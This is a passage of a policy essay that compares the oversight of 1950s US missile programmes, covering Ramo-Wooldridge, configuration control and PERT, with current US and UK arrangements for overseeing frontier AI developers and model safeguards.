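- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal government's personnel office

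They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton is the chair and the others are vice chairs, according to press accounts of the charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models.

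They also divided up some of the work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government about security breaches and other incidents. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* also reports that a committee will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

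The Justice Department has set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, recommend priorities, and act as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors should notify the task force about investigations and charges when it asks. They can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

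| Body | Its part in the arrangements | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models qualify for early examination | Developers choose whether to submit a model |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the repairs | Companies take part voluntarily |
| CISA | Issues directives on cyber defence | Civilian federal agencies must comply |
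| Justice Department | Investigates and prosecutes AI-related crime | Everyone must obey existing criminal law |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies, deals with companies and advises the president | Companies and agencies cooperate, or the president orders the agencies to |

The force cannot enforce incident reporting by laboratories, because it is still considering whether to recommend a legal duty to report. Its charter, as the press described it, leaves that question open. Even so, its leaders have sometimes sounded as if they could give orders. In October they told AI companies that late notification and a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

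The other evidence also suggests that the force can only coordinate. Trump's announcement, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, gives it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". Its members met six companies on 3 December to set dates for internal controls and audits. The White House account of the meeting, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), uses wording that implies consent, describing what the companies "agreed" to do and "will aim" to do.

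The force's leaders do have powers of their own. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and all four leaders can ask the president to give orders to an agency. Their position is a little like Schriever's in September 1955, when he had the president's support but not yet the Gillette Procedures. But even then, the government was paying the companies that built his missiles, which gave him leverage over them that the force lacks.

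### One office or several

The June order has some logic. The NSA knows about cyberattacks, CISA already works to protect civilian networks, and the Justice Department knows how to prosecute. A single new agency would need years to hire people with equivalent expertise, and might do each job less well.

A single office could also abuse its power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that even the voluntary scheme might let an administration punish companies it was in conflict with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes Londoño, notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. The case was unresolved in June.

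Spreading the work among agencies only partly protects against this, because the same president can direct most of them. The May order divided authority among several agencies, and a few executives still stopped it overnight by appealing to the White House. A court or an independent commission would be harder to influence in this way.

The argument for concentrating authority in one office is that shared authority can leave nobody responsible. If a dangerous model escapes, each agency can say that another was in charge of that part of the problem. The Research and Development Board had found that coordination did not work well for missiles either. In an emergency, a laboratory also needs to know which official to call, and that official needs to be able to act.

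The missile programme suggests that one official's power to act quickly can be combined with checks by others. Schriever could make quick decisions about the work, but the Materiel Command signed the contracts, a committee reviewed the annual plan, and headquarters eventually forced him to account for the costs. For frontier AI, one official could have the power to order a laboratory to suspend a dangerous model briefly, while a court or independent board decided within days whether the order should stand.

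Giving one office the authority to act would require legislation. Hindustan Times reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a related criticism of the Super Intelligence Force, saying it had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

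## Finding experts who do not depend on the firms they check

An official with the power to reject a missile or suspend an AI model still needs someone who can judge it. When a technology is new, most people who understand it work for the firms that build it. A government can hire engineers as civil servants, trust the builder's engineers, pay another private firm to check the builder, or support a non-profit to do so.

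In 1954, the Air Force hired a private firm for expertise on its missiles rather than rely on civil servants or the builder's engineers. After years of complaints from other companies, it gave much of that firm's work to a new non-profit in 1960.

### Why Schriever hired a private firm

The Teapot Committee had wanted an organisation like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Johnson reports that Schriever thought missiles were more complex than the bombs, because they combined many different technologies, several of them still immature. Schriever needed people who could do systems engineering, the work of designing and checking a complex product as a whole, especially where its parts interact.

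Neither Schriever nor his scientific advisers thought the Air Force had enough such people, and civil service salaries were too low to attract them. The Air Force employed many engineers at Wright Field, but they specialized mainly in components, and Schriever would use them only if they moved to his offices in California. He later admitted that the firm he hired did for missiles what Wright Field did for aircraft.

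Convair had kept the missile's guidance and electronics in-house, although it had little experience with either. Schriever also thought the aircraft industry as a whole was weak in the relevant physics and too busy with existing orders, and he doubted that good scientists would accept the junior positions it offered. These were mostly doubts about competence, but Convair's engineers would also have had a conflict of interest in checking their own company's missile.

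Schriever was biased in judging this. He called himself "a disciple of the scientists" and thought engineers had narrower training. A general with less faith in physicists might have tried harder to improve Convair.

The firm he chose, Ramo-Wooldridge, was about a year old. Its founders, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had left Hughes Aircraft in 1953. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had encouraged Ramo to leave because Hughes dominated the supply of electronics for military fighters and missiles, and Wilson worried about its eccentric owner, Howard Hughes. Ramo had once lived in the same apartment building as Trevor Gardner, which helped the firm get its first Air Force job, the paperwork for the Teapot Committee.

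Ramo-Wooldridge could pay more than the civil service. It had no factory and so no missile parts to sell. It also had few other contracts, so the Air Force could direct it more easily than an established manufacturer. It was independent of the companies it would check, but it depended heavily on the Air Force for its income.

Donald Quarles, who oversaw research at the Defense Department, insisted that the firm have technical direction, the authority to tell contractors what engineering work to do, rather than only advise. Quarles had come from the telephone company AT&T, where Bell Telephone Laboratories had similar authority over other parts of the business.

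### What Ramo-Wooldridge did

The firm received $25,494 for its work up to June 1954, $833,608 in the following year, and $10,095,545 in the year to June 1956. At first Schriever asked it to run the offices in Inglewood, assess possible contractors and examine the design of Atlas. He added systems engineering and technical direction to its duties as its studies proved useful.

By October 1956 the Air Force and Ramo-Wooldridge had agreed on what systems engineering involved. The firm solved problems where one company's part met another's, checked designs against the Air Force's requirements, and set and monitored the schedule. Its staff also chaired a formal monthly meeting with the contractors and then drafted technical directives. Air Force officers reviewed the directives, and the procurement office changed the contracts where necessary.

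Checking was only part of this work. According to an estimate from May 1957, systems engineering and technical direction took 35 per cent of the firm's budget, and supporting services for Schriever's office took 24 per cent. Auditing the contractors' engineering and helping contractors with specific tasks took 9 per cent each. The firm may therefore sometimes have reviewed work it had helped to produce.

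In one of their more useful checks, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers reviewed Titan, a two-stage missile that the Air Force was developing as a backup to Atlas. They found that the contractor, the Martin Company, had not chosen the best flight path. Their revised path added 600 miles to Titan's range, about as much as cutting the missile's weight by 10 per cent would have.

The firm's findings reached the Air Force quickly because Schriever and Ramo had put their staffs in adjacent offices. Louis Dunn, who led the firm's missile work, sat next to Schriever's technical director, Charles Terhune.

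Getting information from the contractors was harder. In early 1955 Convair and other companies refused to share with Ramo-Wooldridge documents that they had to produce for the programme. Schriever had Ramo prepare a briefing to explain Ramo-Wooldridge's role to the companies. That April the Air Force's representative at Convair's plant wrote that the company had deliberately misled his officers. The Air Force was paying for Atlas, however, and had several ways to put pressure on Convair.

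### The nose-cone study

The study of Atlas's nose cone did the most to establish the firm's reputation. A warhead falls back into the atmosphere at several miles per second and compresses the air in front of it, which becomes extremely hot. The nose cone has to protect the warhead from this heat. Convair's design would have produced so much heat that engineers could not test it in a laboratory.

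H. Julian Allen of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research agency, developed the theory behind a better design. *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (Butz, 1964) describes how Allen showed by calculation that a blunt nose cone could survive re-entry. A blunt shape pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it, so much of the heat stays in the air flowing around the cone instead of reaching its surface.

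Ramo-Wooldridge worked with the Atomic Energy Commission and other scientists to apply this to Atlas. They used trade studies, which show how a change in one quantity, such as the weight of the warhead, affects another, such as the damage to the target. The blunt shape halved the weight of the nose cone and warhead, saving about 3,500 pounds. A lighter load needs less fuel, and because fuel also has to be lifted, the missile then needs even less fuel and fewer engines. The missile could therefore lose 220,000 pounds, or about 63 pounds for each pound saved at the nose.

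The blunt design also produced low enough temperatures for laboratory tests. Lockheed's X-17 test rocket later confirmed Allen's theory in flight.

The study showed why it can be worth paying someone with no stake in a design to question its basic assumptions before anyone builds a factory for it. A builder already committed to a design has less reason to ask whether the product could be half the size.

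The study is weaker evidence that the outsiders had to be a private firm. Allen worked for the government, so the crucial theory came from the public sector. Ramo-Wooldridge worked out what the theory meant for the rest of the missile, which a team of well-paid civil servants might also have done. Two of the firm's former managers later told Butz that much of the original concern about heat had been unfounded.

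### How the adviser became a competitor

The aircraft companies objected to Ramo-Wooldridge from the beginning. The firm could see their designs and helped assess them for contracts, and the companies feared it would later use this knowledge to compete with them. Their trade association also accused Ramo and Wooldridge of acting unethically by leaving Hughes to start a rival. Schriever replied that almost every aircraft company had started that way.

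The association also claimed that the arrangement reduced competition. Schriever answered this more convincingly, arguing that makers of electronics and guidance equipment could now compete for work directly instead of having to win it through a single prime contractor.

On 24 February 1955 the Air Force banned Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for the missiles. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But the founders did not think their company could grow without manufacturing, so they started making computers, semiconductors and aircraft parts, which the ban did not cover.

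The ban weakened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Air Force let Ramo-Wooldridge build hardware to test new nose cones. The company's missile division, by then called Space Technology Laboratories, went on to build space probes, including Pioneer 1, which set an altitude record of 80,000 miles in October 1958. That month Ramo-Wooldridge merged with its main investor, the parts manufacturer Thompson Products, to form TRW.

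TRW tried to keep the division at a distance by making it a separate subsidiary. No TRW director or senior manager sat on its board, and its chairman was James Doolittle, a former bomber pilot who had worked on the Ridenour Report. But TRW still owned the subsidiary and profited from it, so the separate board did little to reassure competitors.

Representative Chet Holifield of California held hearings in February and March 1959. Industry witnesses attacked the laboratories' "intimate and privileged position", while Schriever, Ramo and Dunn defended it. One proposal was to sell the laboratories to public investors, but Air Force Secretary James Douglas rejected it because any private owner would still want to profit from them. Holifield's committee recommended turning them into a non-profit corporation.

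Schriever feared that the best engineers would leave if this happened. Douglas then asked Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology to lead another review. Several of its members had helped choose Ramo-Wooldridge, yet the group also recommended a non-profit, which would take over long-range planning, early system design, the evaluation of contractors' proposals and the monitoring of their technical work.

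The Aerospace Corporation opened on 4 June 1960. Ivan Getting left a vice presidency at the electronics company Raytheon to run it, and some of the laboratories' staff joined him. Schriever insisted that the laboratories keep their role in the missile programmes, so Aerospace took over the rest, mainly the growing space work. The complaints about TRW's inside position ended, although Butz found in 1964 that people were still arguing about how much authority the manufacturers had lost.

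The Air Force began to relax the ban on hardware after only about three years, because the company wanted to grow and the Air Force wanted to use the company's skilled engineers. Converting the work to non-profit status dealt with the problem more directly by removing the shareholders.

### What a non-profit does not solve

Aerospace is one of what the United States now calls federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). These non-profit bodies do long-term technical work for the government under restrictions meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Under federal purchasing rules, such a centre can get unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets. In return, it may not compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts, and it must disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. The agency must review at least every five years whether it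 still needs the centre.

These rules suit an organisation that has to examine rival companies' designs, because a company is more willing to show its work to engineers who cannot later bid against it.

But the government cannot easily find or create such a body. In the mid-1950s the Air Force needed someone to make its air defence radars, aircraft and missiles work together. Bell Telephone Laboratories turned down the job, a plan to use RAND failed, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to give up the work it was already doing. MITRE, a non-profit, eventually took over the university's work. Johnson notes that MITRE never had Ramo-Wooldridge's authority to direct contractors and acted only as a technical consultant.

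FFRDCs also have critics. The aircraft companies saw Aerospace as a powerful competitor because it took on planning and design work that they could have sold. Because a centre does not compete for each task, its sponsor may find it hard to know whether somebody else could do the work better or for less money. Centres are independent of the manufacturers but still depend on the government, and one that gets most of its income from a single agency may hesitate to tell that agency that its favourite programme is failing.

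The government may also lose the ability to judge its advisers. David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, examined this danger in an April 1962 report on research contracting. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), Bell wanted the government to keep relying heavily on private contractors, but he thought it needed enough competent staff of its own to stop their advice from becoming the decision.

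Bell found that government laboratories were losing competence, partly because contractors were hiring away their scientists. He recommended giving the laboratories more challenging work, giving their directors more authority, making civil service rules more flexible and raising salaries. That September, the Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the Defense Department, mostly agreed.

Schriever used a contractor because the government could not pay enough to hire the experts he wanted. If the government keeps hiring contractors for this reason, the best work and the best salaries move outside government, and it becomes still harder to hire good civil servants. A non-profit can have the same effect if it pays more than the government does.

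### The British and American AI institutes

For frontier AI, Britain and the United States have mainly tried putting the experts inside the government, the option that Schriever rejected. Both countries set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI that June to reflect a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

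| | AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Staff in mid-2026 | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's total staff |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Leaders in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director |
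| Publication | Continues to publish research | Stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government had promised an additional £120 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts the loan.

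Members of Congress from both parties want to give CAISI more money. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

#### Hiring from the laboratories

Both institutes have to compete for staff with the companies they test. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the laboratories that build them. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI has trouble recruiting testers because they can easily earn more elsewhere.

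Britain has tried to narrow the pay gap with AI laboratories while keeping experts in the civil service. The AI Security Institute pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while other staff must meet the usual civil service rules. This approach is close to what Bell recommended in 1962. The allowance may not match what a laboratory pays, but the institute has hired senior people.

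Many of the AI Security Institute's experts came from the companies it now tests. In mid-2026 the institute listed Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models.

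Experts who have worked at a laboratory know how it operates and where its tests are likely to be weak, but they may also have friends there, own shares in it or hope to return. Kratsios wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge, but many of them would soon return to the industry. A Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* would make it easier to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

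An expert's past employer can also cause political trouble. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. Excluding everyone who has worked at a major laboratory would avoid such disputes but leave few qualified candidates. It seems more practical to require experts to declare their financial interests and to keep them away from tests of their former employer's models.

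Companies can also make a public body dependent on them by giving it free use of their models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to support Britain's biosecurity work. That work includes a new laboratory, which will receive £100 million from the government and is separate from the AI Security Institute. If the laboratory comes to rely on the credits, the government may find it harder to criticise the companies that provide them.

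Hatheway suggests a model closer to the Aerospace Corporation, in which a network of research institutes at universities or non-profits would have their own computers and take no funding from industry. Such institutes could pay more than the civil service. They would be expensive, since private owners hold, according to Hatheway, nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

#### What they can see and what they have found

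The three agreements CAISI made in May 2026 followed those it made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. RTTNews (2026) reports that the government updated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions. Also in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without saying why. The British institute also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

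The British institute has more published findings than CAISI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a document describing its tests. Transformer found that these documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately. But now that CAISI has stopped publishing, outsiders have little evidence to judge its work by.

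The AI Security Institute also compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on cyberattack skills. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could use this gap to estimate how much time it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with a particular dangerous ability.

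In November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell gave a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they said that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter.

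CAISI's staff have had more trouble getting officials to use their work than Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers, who worked next door to the officers who made the decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence.

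The Associated Press reports that officials have since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could give the staff more influence, but it could also make them dependent on politicians who want to help the companies. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the staff's findings to please the industry.

#### What they cannot do without consent

Both institutes can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, since anyone can download it. They can also test a closed model that is already on sale, much as any customer could. In 2025, CAISI published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones.

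CAISI and the British institute need the developer's agreement for almost everything else. Neither can require a company to hand over an unreleased model, provide a version without safeguards, or show how it uses AI agents internally. If they find a serious flaw, they cannot order the company to fix it or delay the release. Transformer points out that nobody in the American government or at the laboratories has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that the British institute has no direct regulatory powers.

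More money and better staff would improve the tests but not change this. On 30 November 2026 the British government called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records only that Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

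## Keeping track of design changes and schedules

An expert can approve a missile and be wrong a week later because somebody has replaced a valve. Such changes were constant in the missile programme because engineers were still redesigning the missiles while factories built them. The Air Force developed a method for controlling design changes, which has a better record than the method the Navy developed for predicting whether the work would finish on time.

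### Concurrency

Schriever's organisation ran design, testing, production and base construction at the same time, rather than in sequence as in earlier aircraft development, and called this approach concurrency. Johnson points out that Schriever coined the word but did not invent the practice. In peacetime he had to explain his methods to Congress, and the word made his office seem competent, which helped protect it from close scrutiny.

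Concurrency saves time if the early design is roughly right. Suppose a fuel valve sticks and engineers decide to fit a larger one. In a sequential project, they would correct the drawing and change the next prototype. Under concurrency, the factory already has tools for making the old valve, and a dozen finished missiles contain it. The pipes at the launch site fit only that valve, and the crews have learned to service it. All of this has to change too, and each change can cause further problems.

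Johnson describes repeated cases of contractors throwing out production tools, the Air Force rebuilding its bases, and crews retraining soon after they had trained, all of which added to the programme's cost overruns.

### The flight record

The first two Atlas flights, in mid-1957, ended in engine failure, and the third succeeded. The first test series, Atlas A, finished with three successes and five failures. The B and C series, which ran from July 1958 to August 1959, did about as well. Atlas D succeeded on 68 per cent of its flights.

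Of the thirteen Atlas D failures, five resulted from random faults in parts, four from mistakes by personnel, two from engine problems and two from design flaws. The sample is small, but it suggests that making the missile reliable required better parts and more careful work on the ground as well as a better design.

Missiles also blew up before launch. In March 1960 an Atlas exploded at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and destroyed its test facilities, and in December the first Titan I test vehicle did the same. Both exploded while crews were loading liquid propellant.

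The Strategic Air Command, which would have to fire the missiles in a war, told Air Force headquarters in October 1960 that it had "zero probability" of hitting a target during its first year with Atlas, and recommended a large increase in the B-52 bomber fleet. The command had an interest in saying this, because missiles threatened to replace its bombers. But a board with members from three Air Force commands also found serious problems that November. It blamed inadequate testing and training, and poor control over quality and changes to the missiles.

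Engineers had traced a number of test failures to missiles that did not match their drawings. In the rush to fix faults, contractors, launch staff and Air Force officers had modified missiles without recording the changes. An engineer investigating a failure could therefore be working from inaccurate drawings.

### How configuration control worked

The Air Force's answer was configuration control, a formal process in which a board approves every design change and the records match what workers have actually built. It worked roughly as follows:

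1. **Baseline.** The engineers agree on a set of specifications and drawings. After that, nobody may change the design informally.
2. **Request.** An engineer who wants a change describes it in writing and estimates how much it will cost and how long it will delay the work.
3. **Decision.** A board with members from every affected organisation considers what the change would do to each one's work, and approves or rejects it.
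4. **Contract.** If the board approves the change, the government amends the contract and commits itself to the new cost and schedule. If the board does not, a contractor that makes the change anyway has to pay for it.
5. **Record.** Staff update the drawings and note which missiles contain the change.

Johnson gives the example of an engineer who needs to raise the voltage of a missile's power supply from 5 to 7 volts. Every component that uses the power must then change. The power engineer may not know what changes the guidance computer would need, but the guidance engineers do, and the process lets them object before anyone orders new parts.

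The contract step also dealt with the undocumented changes that had caused so much trouble in 1956. Engineers could no longer settle a technical change without addressing who would pay for it.

To judge a change, the board also had to know what each part was for. Space Technology Laboratories, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, developed a procedure for this. Its engineers started with a general requirement, such as delivering a one-megaton warhead 5,000 miles with an accuracy of one mile. They then divided it into thousands of narrower requirements for components and procedures. Anyone who proposed changing a part could trace the requirements that part served.

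#### From Boeing to Minuteman

Aircraft makers had long used a "design freeze", after which an engineer had to submit a formal request to change anything. Boeing had gone further on its civilian and military aircraft. It numbered every item it delivered, kept its records in one connected system, and used a change board to make sure every affected department reviewed each change and set aside the resources to carry it out.

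Boeing brought these methods to Minuteman, a new solid-fuel missile, when it became the contractor for assembly and testing. Boeing did not emphasise the change board in its 1958 proposal, but the Air Force soon saw how useful the board could be and established configuration control on Minuteman in the autumn of 1959. Colonel Samuel Phillips directed the programme from that year until early 1964, according to a profile from DVIDS, the US military's media service. He later joined the Apollo moon programme.

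Sometime between 1958 and 1960, someone realised that the board could control money as well as engineering by rejecting any request without a cost and schedule estimate. Johnson cannot establish whether this was Phillips or a manager at Boeing, but Phillips promoted the idea vigorously. The requirement let managers forecast the programme's cost and hold each group of engineers to its estimates. Atlas got its own board, starting with a missile that flew in September 1960, and the first general regulations followed in 1962.

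The record-keeping was expensive. The VIP Club, a group of retired engineers, describes a Minuteman computer for which staff recorded the voltage, current, power and temperature of every component in every place it was used. The measuring and paperwork raised the cost of a two-cent diode to nearly two dollars. The computers then averaged more than 25,000 hours, almost three years, between failures.

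#### Configuration control or solid fuel?

Minuteman met its schedule and budget and was much more reliable than Atlas or Titan. Johnson credits both configuration control and solid fuel. A solid-fuel rocket has no liquid propellant to leak or turbines to break, and crews do not have to fuel it before launch. Minuteman would probably have failed less often than Atlas even with poor records, so its success cannot show how much the change board contributed.

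The older missiles are a better comparison because they kept their liquid fuel. Atlas, Titan and Thor later became satellite launchers, and from the mid-1960s all three succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, an improvement that solid fuel cannot explain.

Still, configuration control was only one of several changes. Engineers had also begun to stress components until they broke, fire engines while holding the missile down, and collect failure reports in a central database. Inspections and training improved, and the engineers gained experience with each flight. Configuration control very likely prevented failures caused by mismatched drawings and hardware, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes. The case that it helped control costs is stronger, because a board that sees an estimate before it decides can refuse a change that is too expensive.

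### PERT

The Navy's Special Projects Office, under Admiral William Raborn, tracked Polaris's progress on charts that it updated weekly in a Management Center. The office's own *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) described the weaknesses of these charts. Milestones often used words such as "evaluate" or "test", so it was unclear when a contractor had reached one. Contractors sometimes interpreted the milestones differently from the Navy, or measured their progress against others.

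The charts could also hide a serious delay, because nobody had mapped how all the tasks depended on one another. A subsystem might appear "in good shape" because only a minor task was late, even though an important later task depended on that minor one.

In January 1958 a team from the office, the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile builder Lockheed began work on a replacement. They called it PERT, which later stood for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners list definite events, such as the completion of a particular test, and draw a network showing which events must come before others. Engineers then estimate how long each task will take. A computer combines the estimates and calculates the chance of reaching each event on time. It also calculates the slack, which is how late an event can be without delaying the end of the project. The team estimated that the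 Polaris network might need more than 5,000 events.

#### A worked example

For each task, an engineer gives an optimistic time (a), a most likely time (m) and a pessimistic time (b). PERT combines them into an expected time and a variance, which measures the uncertainty:

- Expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6
- Variance = ((b − a) / 6)²

Suppose a contractor must design, build and test a valve, one step after another. The times are in weeks.

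| Task | a | m | b | Expected time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 2.78 |
| Build | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Test | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2.78 |
| Total | | | | 17 | 6.00 |

The most likely times add up to 15 weeks. The expected total is two weeks longer because design and testing could run very late but could not finish very early.

The standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, or about 2.45 weeks. A deadline of 20 weeks is 3 weeks beyond the expected time, or about 1.22 standard deviations. If the total time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the contractor has about an 89 per cent chance of finishing by week 20.

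Now suppose a second contractor is making a pump with the same three estimates, and the engine needs both parts. If delays to one are unrelated to delays to the other, the chance that both arrive by week 20 is 0.89 × 0.89, or about 79 per cent. With five such parts, the chance that all arrive by then falls to about 56 per cent.

Standard PERT calculations followed only the longest path through the network, so they would still have given 89 per cent. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard ship whose schedule had 57 paths leading to one delivery milestone, which was already five days late. A review of that programme two months earlier had identified only one risk. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

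*An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* looks at other possible errors, including the assumed shape of the distribution of task times and the formula for the standard deviation. The Navy team warned that the results could be no better than the engineers' estimates. It also worried about adding to the engineers' work, and about reports becoming distorted as they passed up through layers of evaluators.

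### Sapolsky's finding

Polaris entered service in 1960, and PERT became famous. Air & Space Forces Magazine said PERT could predict critical problems "long before they occur" and help managers choose the best of several possible changes.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT did at least as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to help manage it. In a separate account of PERT, Sapolsky says that it had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, although the Special Projects Office deliberately encouraged the belief that it did. In a passage that Laufer (2014) quotes, Sapolsky says that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed", as long as people believed in them. The office won its battles for money and priority, and kept the government's comptrollers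 and auditors away.

The dates support Sapolsky. The office started work on Polaris in 1955, and in July 1958 it was only beginning to apply PERT to selected subsystems. Many of the main technical decisions must have come earlier.

Other things explain the success better. Reviewing the book in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, Pryce (2011) mentions the perceived strategic need for the missile, the competence of the office's managers, and a technical plan that did not depend on fundamental advances. The office was also good at bureaucratic politics. It set Polaris apart from competing programmes, brought possible opponents into its decisions, and gave up some short-term gains to build lasting support.

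Later writers have mostly agreed with Sapolsky. Laufer also quotes the management scholars Davies and Hobday, who say that the office did not use PERT to build the system. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, supports Sapolsky and complains that project management research has generally ignored his finding. But Engwall thinks planning techniques can be useful. A shared chart gives people from different specialities something to coordinate around. It can also build trust and make an uncertain future seem predictable enough to plan for. PERT may have helped in these ways even if its probabilities were wrong.

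An overseer needs to know whether a method changes decisions or only impresses visitors. With configuration control, the overseer can ask to see the requests that the board rejected and the contracts that it changed. With PERT, the overseer could ask for the last ten warnings of delay and check whether anyone moved staff or money in response.

A chart that is mainly for show can still help a programme, as PERT charts helped Polaris. But the comptrollers and auditors whom PERT kept away were overseers, so an overseer should be especially suspicious of an impressive display.

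### A baseline for an AI model

AI developers change their models far more often than the Air Force changed its missiles. They retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or adjust the filters that block dangerous answers. Any of these changes can make an earlier safety test out of date. Applied to a model, the steps of configuration control might look like this:

| Step | Minuteman | AI model |
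|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Specifications and drawings | The trained model, its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, with the test results for that combination |
| Request | The change, its cost and the delay | The change and the test results it may invalidate |
| Decision | A board from all affected organisations | Staff responsible for training, security, safeguards and testing, and ideally an outsider |
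| Enforcement | A change to the government's contract | The company's own rules, unless a law applies |
| Record | Which missiles contain the change | Which version is running where, and with which safeguards |

The baseline has to include the safeguards because the same model is more dangerous without them. Anthropic accepted this in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, which assessed both its models and its protections. But the report missed a large gap, which the company disclosed that August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers, and that about 50,000 people had access.

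A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said other similar problems were now more likely to exist. This resembles the undocumented changes on the launch pad, since the company had assessed a system with filters while some people were using one without them. With a record of which safeguards were running on each platform, the company could have found the gap much sooner.

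#### What to test after a change

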